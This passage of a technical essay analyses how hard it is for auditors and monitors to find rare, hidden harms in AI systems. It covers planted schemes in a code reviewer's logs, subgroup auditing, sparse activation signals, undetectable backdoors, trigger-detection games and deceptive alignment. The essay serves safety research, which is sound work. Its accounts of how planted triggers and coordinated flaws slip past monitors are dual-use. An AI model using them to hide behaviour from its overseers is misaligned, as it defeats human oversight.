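Suppose the hidden group has 10,000 sessions, and 52.5 percent of the pairs within it share a link, compared with half of unrelated pairs. The group adds 1.25 million links, which raises the total by 3.5 standard deviations, so counting links detects it fairly reliably. But each member has only about 250 extra links, which is half a standard deviation, and the spectral strength is 0.5. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* cites a proof that low-degree polynomials cannot recover the members when this strength is below $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. An exhaustive search could still find most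 of them, because a group of 10,000 this dense would not arise by chance.

Detection is easier here because the total pools the evidence from about $k^2/2$ pairs, while the evidence about any one member comes from only $k$ pairs. The shift in the total is $k/\sqrt{2n}$ times the spectral strength, so the total has the advantage only for groups of more than about 1,400 in a million. It has no advantage for the 200 flaws.

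*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) gives evidence that recovery in this range is very slow. For the version with scores, where members' scores are $\lambda$ standard deviations higher, the running time is roughly exponential in $1/\lambda^2$, about what the best known algorithms take. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and $1/\lambda^2$ is 400. If the auditor already knew 400 members, another member would have 210 links to them on average and an outsider 200, with a standard deviation of 10. So an auditor has to guess hundreds of members correctly before the links start to separate members from outsiders. Li's result is conditional on the low-degree heuristic for a related testing problem.

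Asking for only part of the list does not make recovery much easier. Wu and Xu (2018), in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, distinguish recovery that is better than guessing, recovery with few mistakes, and exact recovery. The weakest of these would often be enough for an auditor, because investigators could start from a shortlist containing half the scheme. But *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* finds that in most of the models it considers, the versions of recovery differ only by factors smaller than any power of $n$. For shapes other than dense groups, *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) establishes when exact recovery is statistically possible, but leaves open when fast methods begin to succeed.

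Detection's advantage over recovery also depends on knowing the normal link rate very precisely. In the example, the group raises the overall link rate from 50 percent to 50.00025 percent. An auditor who estimated the normal rate from the same log would include the group's own links in the estimate and see no difference. The count is useful only if the auditor has a separate log that is known to be clean and has the same background rate to about six digits, and no real log would match that closely. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* uses a version of the problem in which the null network has the same overall density as the planted one, so the total number of links does not distinguish them. Assuming a somewhat stronger form of the planted clique conjecture, it proves that detection is then hard for part of the range where counting used to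 succeed. Without a usable count, detection in an audit is therefore likely to be about as hard as recovery.

### Logs are not random networks

Real sessions also cluster for harmless reasons. If 500 sessions are automatic retries of one change, they form a clique more than twice the size of the scheme, and any search for dense groups will return them first. Shared topics create even larger clusters. Suppose 5,000 sessions concern the login system, and half the pairs among them share a link, against 1 percent elsewhere. These sessions add about six million links above the background rate, while the 200 flaws, with 10 percent of their pairs linked, add about 1,800. The auditor would have to remove duplicates and estimate a separate background rate for each topic, customer and programming language before treating an unusually dense group as evidence of a scheme.

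An auditor can also find a scheme through its structure. If all 200 flaws are in one topic with 5,000 sessions, and the auditor can tighten the rule until the rates of 1 and 10 percent hold within that topic, the spectral strength rises from 0.18 to 2.6 and the group is easy to find. Knowing that exactly one flaw got through on each of 200 days, with 5,000 sessions a day, is much less helpful than it sounds. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* relies on the corresponding conjecture for cliques, that knowing each of $k$ equal batches contains one member does not bring the threshold below $\sqrt n$. Evidence from both low-degree polynomials and statistical queries supports the conjecture.

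Semirandom models make the background less artificial by letting an adversary change part of a random network. In *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models*, Elimelech and Huleihel (2025) allow the adversary to delete any links outside the planted group. These deletions remove only coincidental links, much as happens in a log when two products have nothing to do with each other, but they make the simple tests fail. In the example with 10,000 sessions, deleting 1.25 million of the 250 billion other links brings the total back to normal. The adversary can hide a planted star just as easily by deleting other links at its centre. In simulations with up to 2,000 points, deleting a third of the outside links kept the test for the best-connected point close to chance.

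The exhaustive scan still works despite deletions, because they cannot create a dense group where none existed. Elimelech and Huleihel's fast test, based on convex optimisation, also works when the number of planted links, divided by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the group's own link table, is at least a constant times $\sqrt n$. For a clique this ratio is $k/4$, so the threshold for $k$ is still on the order of $\sqrt n$, and robustness raises it by only a constant factor.

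Retries and topics add links, so deletions cannot represent them. Guruswami and Wang allow an adversary to add links among the outsiders, which can create false groups, but the links between members and outsiders must still be random. In a log, those links would not be random, because a flaw in payment code fits with other oversights in payment code whether or not those oversights belong to the scheme.

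*On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs* (Agrimonti, Bressan and d'Orsi, 2025) drops that requirement too. The background can be any network, and only the clique's position is random. The algorithm sorts the points by number of links and looks for a clique among the first few, then among progressively more. This works because a randomly placed clique raises its members' link counts whatever the background looks like. When the clique contains a fixed share of all points, and no point in the background has links to nearly all the others, the algorithm finds a clique that also contains a fixed share. Under a standard conjecture, no fast algorithm can do this if an adversary chooses both the background and the clique's position.

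That result is too weak to help at the scale of an audit. Even if half of a million sessions formed a clique, and no session in the background had links to more than half the others, the theorem would guarantee finding a clique of only 0.003 points. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantee, but the 200 flaws are 0.02 percent of the log, not half. Agrimonti and colleagues also construct backgrounds in which the points with the most links are no more likely than the rest to belong to the clique, so sorting by number of links does not help find it. A real scheme would also not be placed at random, because whoever arranged it would choose flaws that fit the system under attack.

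### What clustering tools catch

Companies that analyse usage logs mostly avoid comparing all pairs. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, turns the summaries into lists of numbers called embeddings, and groups similar embeddings. A model then names each group for human analysts. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. That figure measures how well Clio describes the bulk of a log, and is weak evidence of its recall for a group of 200 conversations in a million.

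Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. A system for monitoring computer use that Anthropic published in 2025 summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal harms, such as click farms, that are visible only in aggregate.

These tools are fast because two prompts that both resemble a third usually resemble each other. Similar records therefore sit in one region of the embedding space, and the tool only has to compare each record with a few thousand cluster centres. But flaws that are useful to the same attacker need not be similar. A missing input check and an excessive permission, for example, are useful together because they are different. Clustering would group the first with thousands of other missing checks and the second with thousands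 of other excessive permissions. If the 200 flaws were spread evenly over 20 clusters of 1,000 sessions, each cluster would contain only ten of them, and its summary would describe ordinary oversights.

Fraud investigators search for dense groups directly. Fraudar, an algorithm from 2016, repeatedly removes the account that contributes least to the density of the network and keeps the densest set it passes through. It gives less weight to links with popular accounts, so fraudsters cannot hide by following celebrities. On a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follower links, it returned a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posts showing that they used services that sell followers. We can't tell from this result how many fraudulent accounts it missed.

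The method suits bought followers because they have many links to one another in a network where random pairs almost never have any. Without weights, it looks for the group with the most links per member. It returns nearly the whole log unless each member of a scheme has more links within the scheme than an ordinary session has in total. If 10 percent of the pairs among the 200 flaws are linked, each flaw has about 20 links to the others. The comparison rule would have to link fewer than one in 50,000 unrelated pairs for the scheme to be the densest group in the log.

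## Harm tied to a rare combination of features

An auditor can also describe each session by a list of features and look for a combination that the flawed sessions share, without comparing sessions with one another. Suppose the company records 100 yes-or-no attributes of every session, such as whether the change touches login code and whether its author joined this year, and each attribute splits the log in half independently of the others. The log contains 10,000 innocent oversights, spread evenly, but the 200 flaws are all in sessions that meet the same six conditions. About 15,600 sessions meet all six. At the overall rate, those sessions would contain 159 oversights, but they contain about 356.

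An auditor who knew the six conditions would notice the excess immediately. Without knowing them, the auditor has to consider about 76 billion subgroups, because there are 1.2 billion ways to choose six attributes from 100 and 64 ways to set their values. The log has enough information to support that many comparisons. The probability of 356 oversights occurring by chance in any one subgroup of this size is about $e^{-90}$, and there are only about $e^{25}$ subgroups, so chance almost certainly wouldn't produce an excess this large in any of them. The exponent of 90 is proportional to the length of the log. Testing one subgroup named in advance would take an exponent of about 3, or 33,000 sessions. Testing all 76 billion would take an exponent of about 28, or 310,000 sessions, because the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

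The time a naive search takes grows in proportion to the number of subgroups. Checking 76 billion subgroups against a million sessions takes less than a tenth of a second at $10^{18}$ steps a second. With 10,000 attributes, the logarithm of the number of subgroups only doubles, to about 53, but the search takes 2,800 years. If a subgroup can have any number of conditions, even 100 attributes are too many to search, because each can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives $3^{100}$ subgroups, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The logarithm of that is 110, so 1.3 million sessions would contain enough information to pick out the right subgroup.

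### Auditing as a learning problem

Fairness researchers have studied this problem most closely, because discrimination can be invisible when each attribute is examined separately. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a case in which five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The evidence showed no discrimination against women as a whole, and the court refused to consider Black women as a separate class. The judge worried about how many other protected classes would follow if it did.

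Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, measure a subgroup's violation as αβ, where α is the subgroup's share of the population and β is the difference between its rate of some decision and the overall rate. They prove that finding a subgroup with a large violation is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In weak agnostic learning, a learner receives labelled examples and a class of simple rules, at least one of which predicts the labels somewhat better than a coin toss. The learner must find a rule in the class that also predicts better than a coin toss, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule needs to fit the labels perfectly.

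To see the connection, suppose a model approves half of all cases, and approves more than half in some subgroup. Someone who predicts "approved" inside the subgroup and "rejected" outside it will be right with probability

$$\frac12 + 2\alpha\beta.$$

A subgroup with a violation is therefore a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. Conversely, any learning problem can be turned into an auditing problem by treating its labels as the decisions of some model. In the code reviewer's log, the auditor can balance the data by keeping all 10,200 oversights and an equal number of clean sessions. The six conditions then predict which sessions contain an oversight with 51 percent accuracy, and the auditor has to find a rule that does about as well.

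Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can do this for every data set, even if the rules are plain conjunctions such as "A and B and not C". This is a worst-case result, unlike the hardness of planted clique, so it guarantees only that some data sets are difficult. The equivalence of Kearns and colleagues also holds separately for each distribution, so a learning method that works well on a particular log can be used to audit that log.

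The difficulty of the search depends on how the attributes are distributed. For arbitrary distributions, *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025) gives an algorithm for rules of the form "A or B or C", which become conjunctions when negated. With $n$ attributes, it needs roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Independent, evenly split attributes are easier, because each condition halves the subgroup. A violation of size ε requires a subgroup containing at least a share ε of the population. Such a subgroup can have at most $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ conditions, so an exhaustive search takes about $n^{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}$ steps. *Agnostic Learning of Disjunctions on Symmetric Distributions* (2014) achieves a similar running time whenever relabelling the attributes leaves their distribution unchanged. It also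 shows that a much faster method for independent, evenly split attributes would speed up the search for parities in noisy data, where Gaussian elimination fails.

Continuous features allow another kind of subgroup, called a halfspace, which contains the records where a weighted sum of the features exceeds some threshold. Hsu and colleagues consider normally distributed features. If the threshold is zero, so that every subgroup contains half the population, an auditor can find violations of any fixed size in polynomial time. Efficient tests can also check whether the data are close enough to normal for an audit that finds no violations to count as a guarantee. If the threshold can take any value, no polynomial-time auditor can give a useful guarantee, even about whether a harmed subgroup exists. This result assumes that it is hard to solve learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations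 in modular arithmetic that underlies much of modern cryptography.

Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend the hardness to thresholds of zero. Their result does not contradict the earlier algorithm, because it concerns violations that shrink as the number of features $d$ grows, roughly like $1/\sqrt{\log d}$. For 10,000 features, that expression is about 0.33, but no halfspace subgroup can have a violation above 0.25, so the theorem gives little guidance at that size. In their construction, the features are ordinary, but the harm switches on and off in regular stripes along a secret direction, blurred by noise. Someone could deliberately build such a failure into a model, but there is no particular reason to expect it from ordinary training.

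### How practical auditors perform

Kearns and colleagues also built a practical algorithm that works as a game between two players. A learner adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors, and an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, which the learner must then take into account. The guarantees assume that both players solve their problems perfectly. In practice, both use linear regression, which is fast but can miss the worst subgroup.

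They tested it by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The auditor looked for differences in false-positive rates across halfspace subgroups defined by 18 attributes, most of them racial. After several thousand rounds, the algorithm had produced a range of classifiers. The classifier at one end had an error of 12 percent, and the largest violation found was 0.025, which could mean a 25-point difference in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The classifier at the other end had an error of 21 percent, and the auditor found no violation.

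In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on four data sets. The algorithm converged well on two, but on one of the others it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. On three of the four data sets, training a classifier to be fair on each attribute separately left it much less fair to subgroups.

The violation a regression finds is only a lower bound on the worst one. To check their auditor, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes in the crime data to two and examined every subgroup in a grid of 400. Before the fairness training, 61 percent of these subgroups had violations above 0.02, and after 1,301 rounds none exceeded 0.0028. This is good evidence that the method works with two attributes. An equally fine grid over all 18 would have about $3 \times 10^{23}$ subgroups, so the exhaustive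 check is feasible only with few attributes, where the search is easy. Hsu and colleagues add that commercial optimisation software does not solve the problem either, because it uses shortcuts and makes rounding errors, so its failure to find such a subgroup does not prove that none exists.

Work on multicalibration added a way to repair the violations an auditor finds. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, and multicalibrated if this also holds within every subgroup in some large class. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), use a weak agnostic learner to find a subgroup where the predictions are off, correct them there, and repeat until the learner finds no more. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that auditing is also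 equivalent to agnostic learning for a general form of calibration. If the auditor returns only weak evidence of a violation, the repair is slower but just as thorough. Small violations that the auditor overlooks remain in the final predictor, so multicalibration is hard to achieve when violations are hard to find.

### A faint direction among many measurements

An auditor with white-box access can record thousands of internal activations for each session. A harmful behaviour might appear there as a slight tendency of a few activations to rise and fall together. Sparse principal component analysis is the standard model of this problem. Each record is a list of $d$ numbers. Under the null distribution, they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Under the planted distribution, which statisticians call the spiked covariance model, their covariance matrix is

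$$I+\beta xx^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $x$ is a hidden direction. It has $k$ nonzero entries, each equal to $1/\sqrt k$ or $-1/\sqrt k$. The variance of the records is $1+\beta$ along $x$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

Take $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $\beta = 1$, so that the variance along $x$ is doubled. This is a large effect for someone who knows $x$, but the correlation between any two of the 50 features is only about 0.02. There are about $3 \times 10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 features. As with subgroups, the number of records that an exhaustive search needs depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. It is on the order of

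$$\frac{k\log d}{\beta^2},$$

which is about 460 here, ignoring constants.

Fast methods work from the measured covariances. With $N$ records, the measured covariance of two unrelated features is typically off by about $1/\sqrt N$, and the covariance produced by the hidden direction is $\beta/k$. The error equals this covariance when $N = k^2/\beta^2$, or 2,500 records. Ordinary principal component analysis, which does not use sparsity, needs about $d/\beta^2$, or 10,000 records. This agrees with the thresholds Wein gives, where known polynomial-time methods need about the smaller of $k^2/\beta^2$ and $d/\beta^2$ records.

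The constants can matter more than these formulas suggest. A test for a single correlated pair has to find a correlation larger than the largest of 50 million chance correlations, which takes about 80,000 records. At this size, ordinary principal component analysis would need less data.

The evidence that the range between 460 and 2,500 is hard comes partly from Berthet and Rigollet's 2013 reduction from planted clique. In outline, it works like this:

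1. Split the points of the network into two halves. Treat each point in the first half as a record and each point in the second half as a feature.
2. Write +1 where a record and a feature share a link and −1 where they do not.
3. Multiply each record by a random sign, so that the average of every feature is zero.

Without a clique, the records are pure noise. With a clique, each record that belongs to it has the same value in all the clique features, which raises the variance along one sparse direction. For example, a clique of 400 in a network of a million points gives 500,000 records of 500,000 features, with 8 percent extra variance along a direction that involves about 200 of the features. By the formulas above, exhaustive search needs about 400,000 such records and fast methods need about six million. A fast method that succeeded with 500,000 would therefore find planted cliques smaller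 than $\sqrt n$. These records consist of +1s and −1s, so the original result applies to tests that also work on non-normal data. Later reductions cover the normal model.

### Closing the gap with more records

The auditor is looking for the same 50 features however many records the log contains, whereas in planted clique the number of unknowns grows with the data. The search might be infeasible with 500 records, but with 10,000 the auditor can find the direction using standard software. More records can therefore substitute for computation, provided the new ones come from the same distribution.

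The gap remains for fainter signals. With a million sessions, exhaustive search could detect about 2 percent extra variance along the hidden direction, while fast methods would need about 5 percent. More sessions lower both thresholds but don't change their ratio.

Rarity also weakens the signal. If the 50 activations move together in only 200 of a million sessions, the extra covariance averaged over the log is 5,000 times smaller. Methods that rely on covariances then need 25 million times as many records, or about 12 billion for exhaustive search and 62 billion for fast methods. The million sessions are too few for either, so the obstacle is a lack of data.

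### Spurious correlations and an assumed hard problem

An image classifier may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, and then fail when the background changes. One remedy is to train on data from several environments and keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether this remedy can face a computational-statistical gap, where the data determine those features but finding them is computationally hard.

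The construction begins with records whose label depends only on a hidden sparse combination of features. It then adds one feature, equal to the label multiplied by a number that differs between environments, plus noise. This feature is spurious because its relationship to the label changes between environments. The hidden combination is the only good predictor that is stable across them. Exhaustive search can find it from a polynomial number of records. A fast algorithm that came close to it would also solve the original problem, which lacks the added feature. Two environments are enough for the argument.

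The conclusion depends on the original problem being hard, which Zhou and colleagues assume. The added feature contributes no difficulty, because its changing correlation with the label makes it easy to identify. The theorem therefore shows only that if the original problem is hard, it remains hard with several environments. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow from the known reductions from planted clique. The closest of these concern the correlation between two sets of features, and replacing one set with a single label can make the problem easy.

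The assumption is also stronger than what theorists believe about sparse principal component analysis. As written, it rules out fast algorithms that use any polynomial number of records, but a fast algorithm can find the sparse component with $k^2$ records. If a problem satisfied the assumption, more data could not close its gap. The striped harm in Huang and Juba's construction comes closer to this, because learning with errors is thought to stay hard even with very large numbers of samples.

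In the experiments, the gap closes with more data. On synthetic data with 20 features, four of them stable, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. There are only 4,845 sets of four features to try, so this result measures how much data the fast methods waste and is not evidence of computational hardness. On coloured images of handwritten digits, a method for learning stable features was ten percentage points less accurate than a classifier given grey versions of the images when both had 500 training examples, and two points less accurate with 2,000. The grey images had the spurious colour removed in advance, so this comparison is also weak evidence of a computational gap.

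The differences between environments mattered more. When Zhou and colleagues made the environments in their synthetic data more varied, the share of stable features they identified rose from 20 to 100 percent. If the environments do not differ, no amount of data or computation can separate the stable features from the spurious ones.

### When single features give the combination away

A label can make a sparse combination much easier to find. Suppose an auditor can score how harmful each session was, and the score is mostly a weighted sum of 50 activations out of 10,000, with weights of equal size. Each of the 50 then has a correlation of up to 0.14 with the score, seven times the correlation between pairs of features in the earlier example. The auditor can test each activation separately and keep those with the strongest correlations. Zhou and colleagues show that this takes on the order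 of $k\log d$ records, the same order as exhaustive search needs without a label, so there is no gap in this case.

The six conditions in the code reviewer's log are also easier to find than the number of subgroups suggests. All 200 flaws satisfy each condition, so each condition alone raises the count of oversights a little, and any few of them together raise it more:

| Conditions checked together | Subgroups to check | Excess in a correct subgroup (standard deviations) | Largest excess expected by chance |
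|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 19,800 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 63 million | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 76 billion | 16 | 6.7 |

An auditor who checks every set of four conditions will find part of the combination and can then add the remaining conditions one at a time. A greedy search takes even less computation. It keeps only the attributes whose individual excess is at least one standard deviation, which leaves about 35 of the 100, usually including five of the six in the combination. Those 35 form only 52,360 sets of four. With 10,000 attributes, this kind of shortlist makes the search feasible.

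Greedy search fails when the parts of a combination look normal. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. It accepts half of all men, women, Black people and white people. With six attributes, the equivalent is a scheme whose flaws occur only in sessions that meet an odd number of six conditions. If there were 1,000 such flaws, those sessions would have an excess of 9.5 standard deviations, well above what chance would produce among the 1.2 billion sets of six attributes. But every subgroup defined by five or fewer conditions would have the normal rate. The auditor would have to examine sets of six from the start, which is feasible with 100 attributes but would take about 44 years with 10,000 at $10^{18}$ steps a second. Faster algorithms for noisy parities reduce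 the exponent in the running time, but it still grows with the number of attributes in the combination.

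## Searching a model for the input that makes it fail

A log only records failures that have already happened, and no session has triggered the code reviewer's failure with the encryption library and Portuguese comments. An auditor with the reviewer's weights still has all the information needed to find that failure, if the reviewer always outputs its top-scoring answer. The only obstacle is the computation required to search for an input that triggers it.

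### Hard for some networks, unknown for most

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this search is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The idea is to turn a logical formula into a network. Take a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. One unit can compute

$$\max(0,\ 1-A-B-(1-C)),$$

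which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up these units gives the number of failed clauses, so an input that makes the total zero satisfies the whole formula. A fast method that found such inputs in every network would therefore solve every problem in NP.

Like any NP-hardness result, the theorem concerns only the worst case. The search could still be easy for almost every network that training produces, just as commercial software routinely solves million-variable logical formulas from chip design. Ordinary training is not designed to encode difficult formulas. The search also has no counterpart of the planted clique conjecture, because nobody can describe the distribution of trained networks well enough to say whether typical ones are hard to search.

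Exact methods only handle small networks. Katz and colleagues used theirs to check properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Large language models have millions of units.

### Near misses and isolated triggers

Suppose a failure requires a 20-letter password. If something in the model changes with each correct letter, an auditor can find the letters one at a time in at most 520 tries. If nothing changes until all 20 are correct, the auditor may need up to about $2\times10^{28}$ tries. RareTrap's search for long responses was like the first case, and Srivastava's hash triggers are like the second.

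An auditor with access to a model's weights can detect near misses that don't appear in its outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and without random sampling it outputs the token with the highest logit. A harmful token's logit can rise a long way before the model outputs that token. The auditor can measure this rise and calculate roughly which changes to the prompt would increase it further.

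A trigger could also be hidden so well that access to the weights doesn't help find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under assumptions related to planted clique, some deliberately planted triggers can't be detected by any efficient method. This gives no reason to expect ordinary training to hide a failure this well. The proofs also depend on hardness assumptions, which can fail even after years of study. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE relied on a different problem, so the break is not evidence against the planted clique conjecture.

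### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A monitor that checks each input as it comes in has an easier job than an auditor who must find the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this job as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean model from some class of models that answer yes or no.
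2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the clean model on the trigger, and may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, at even odds, and has to decide which.

The random choice in the second step is essential. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the clean model, it could choose one that already gave an odd answer on the trigger, then alter it by removing that answer. The defender could not then tell which of the two models was the clean one.

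With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of error is on the order of $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of models. This is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the two models differ on one input in a million. The defender runs the suspect model on 200,000 random inputs and uses its answers to predict what a normal model would do on the input being checked. About 82 percent of these samples contain none of the inputs where the two models differ, so the defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the suspect model's actual answer, the defender reports a trigger. The defender's error rate is provably at most about 1.5 percent.

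This defence catches rarer triggers more easily because they contaminate fewer of the samples, whereas random testing is more likely to miss them. But the guarantee is of little use for a large network, whose VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights. With 100 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only triggers much rarer than one in 100 billion inputs, and the defender would need samples of more than 100 billion inputs.

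The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time. If a class of models has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that any easily learned class is also easy to defend. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game when the trigger is a single input. This is therefore a computational-statistical gap where the data are a model's description instead of a log.

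Defence can be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a tree with up to 1,000 leaves, an input of random bits reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep at most 0.1 percent of the time. If a clean tree and an altered tree disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. For them to disagree on less than one input in a trillion, the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 40. The clean tree's leaf is almost certainly less than 20 questions deep, so the altered tree's leaf must be more than 20 deep. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the questions the altered tree asks about it, without needing any samples.

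Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it examines how the model reached its answer. They hope for similar defences in other kinds of model, but they describe an obstacle found by Thomas Read. In his example, two logical formulas differ on only one input, yet that input gives every gate in the altered formula a combination of values that the gate often receives. A monitor that checks each gate separately for unusual activity would miss that input.

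Triggers are of interest because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model cooperates when it detects signs of being in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. The game represents this imperfectly. Nobody would choose the trigger at random, as happens in the game, and a defence that trains a new model might reproduce the problem, since training created it. On the other hand, a developer has the full training history, which the defender in the game does not see.

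### Estimating a failure without finding it

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular output, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output as $2^{-256}$ by treating the function as random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses this example to show that estimating how often a model fails can be far easier than finding a failure. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also produced the work on the trigger game.

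Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, and asked how often a given token had the highest logit. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to get the true probabilities, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to come up even once under plain sampling.

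| Method | How it works | Needs an input that triggers the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent token gradients | Favours tokens that raise the target's logit on average, one position at a time | Yes |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Changes one token after another in a random walk that favours high logits | Yes |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts | No |
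| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one | No |

The first two methods are forms of importance sampling. They draw prompts from a distribution in which the target output is more common, then correct for the change by reweighting, so a prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution gets a thousandth of the weight. The third method can turn 65,536 sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones by recombining the two parts of each set, but it assumes that the parts are independent.

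Both forms of importance sampling beat the decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is about the best plain sampling could do. The token-gradient method did best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison on the same models with a score that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering prompt and gave an estimate of zero. The decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest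 tokens.

The paper's method applies a rising cutoff like RareTrap's to activations instead of prompts, and scores each activation by the target token's margin over the other tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition performed best, so an auditor who fears missing a failure more than raising a false alarm might prefer it. The paper's method samples from a simplified distribution of activations, so its estimate can include activations that no real prompt would produce.

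All of these tests concern a single token, whereas most harmful behaviour takes a whole answer or a series of actions. Two later papers deal with longer outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a full answer as a path of random steps and applies rare-event methods to it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, let the original model write many answers at once and regularly shift the sampling budget towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. This method also depends on near misses, because it can't favour a partial answer that gives no sign that it will end in the rare event.

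### Reading the probability off the weights

ARC's longer-term aim is to estimate rare failures without running the model on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple layered networks with random weights. For inputs that follow a bell curve, the method calculates how each layer changes the averages, correlations and higher-order departures from a bell curve.

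For a network with $n$ units in each layer, the best version reaches a given accuracy about $n$ times faster than sampling, provided the required accuracy is high and the network is wide enough for its depth. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling using 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The new method used about the same amount of computation, and its typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It had a lower error than every other method they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

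These networks have learned nothing, so they have no harmful behaviour to find. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Alignment Research Center's post about the result, explains that training can make particular high-order departures important, and that the algorithm would have no way to identify which ones to track. The researchers hope to build up that information during training, with a small update at each step. They are still far from this. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes a 432-parameter model for which the researchers would consider just matching random sampling a major breakthrough.

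Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what such an analysis could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it instead of $10^{18}$. However, the analysis has to derive this independence from the model's structure. If one hidden trigger switched on all three conditions together, the true probability could be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A method that assumes independence whenever it finds no connection could therefore fail in the cases an auditor worries about.

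### How success grows with attempts

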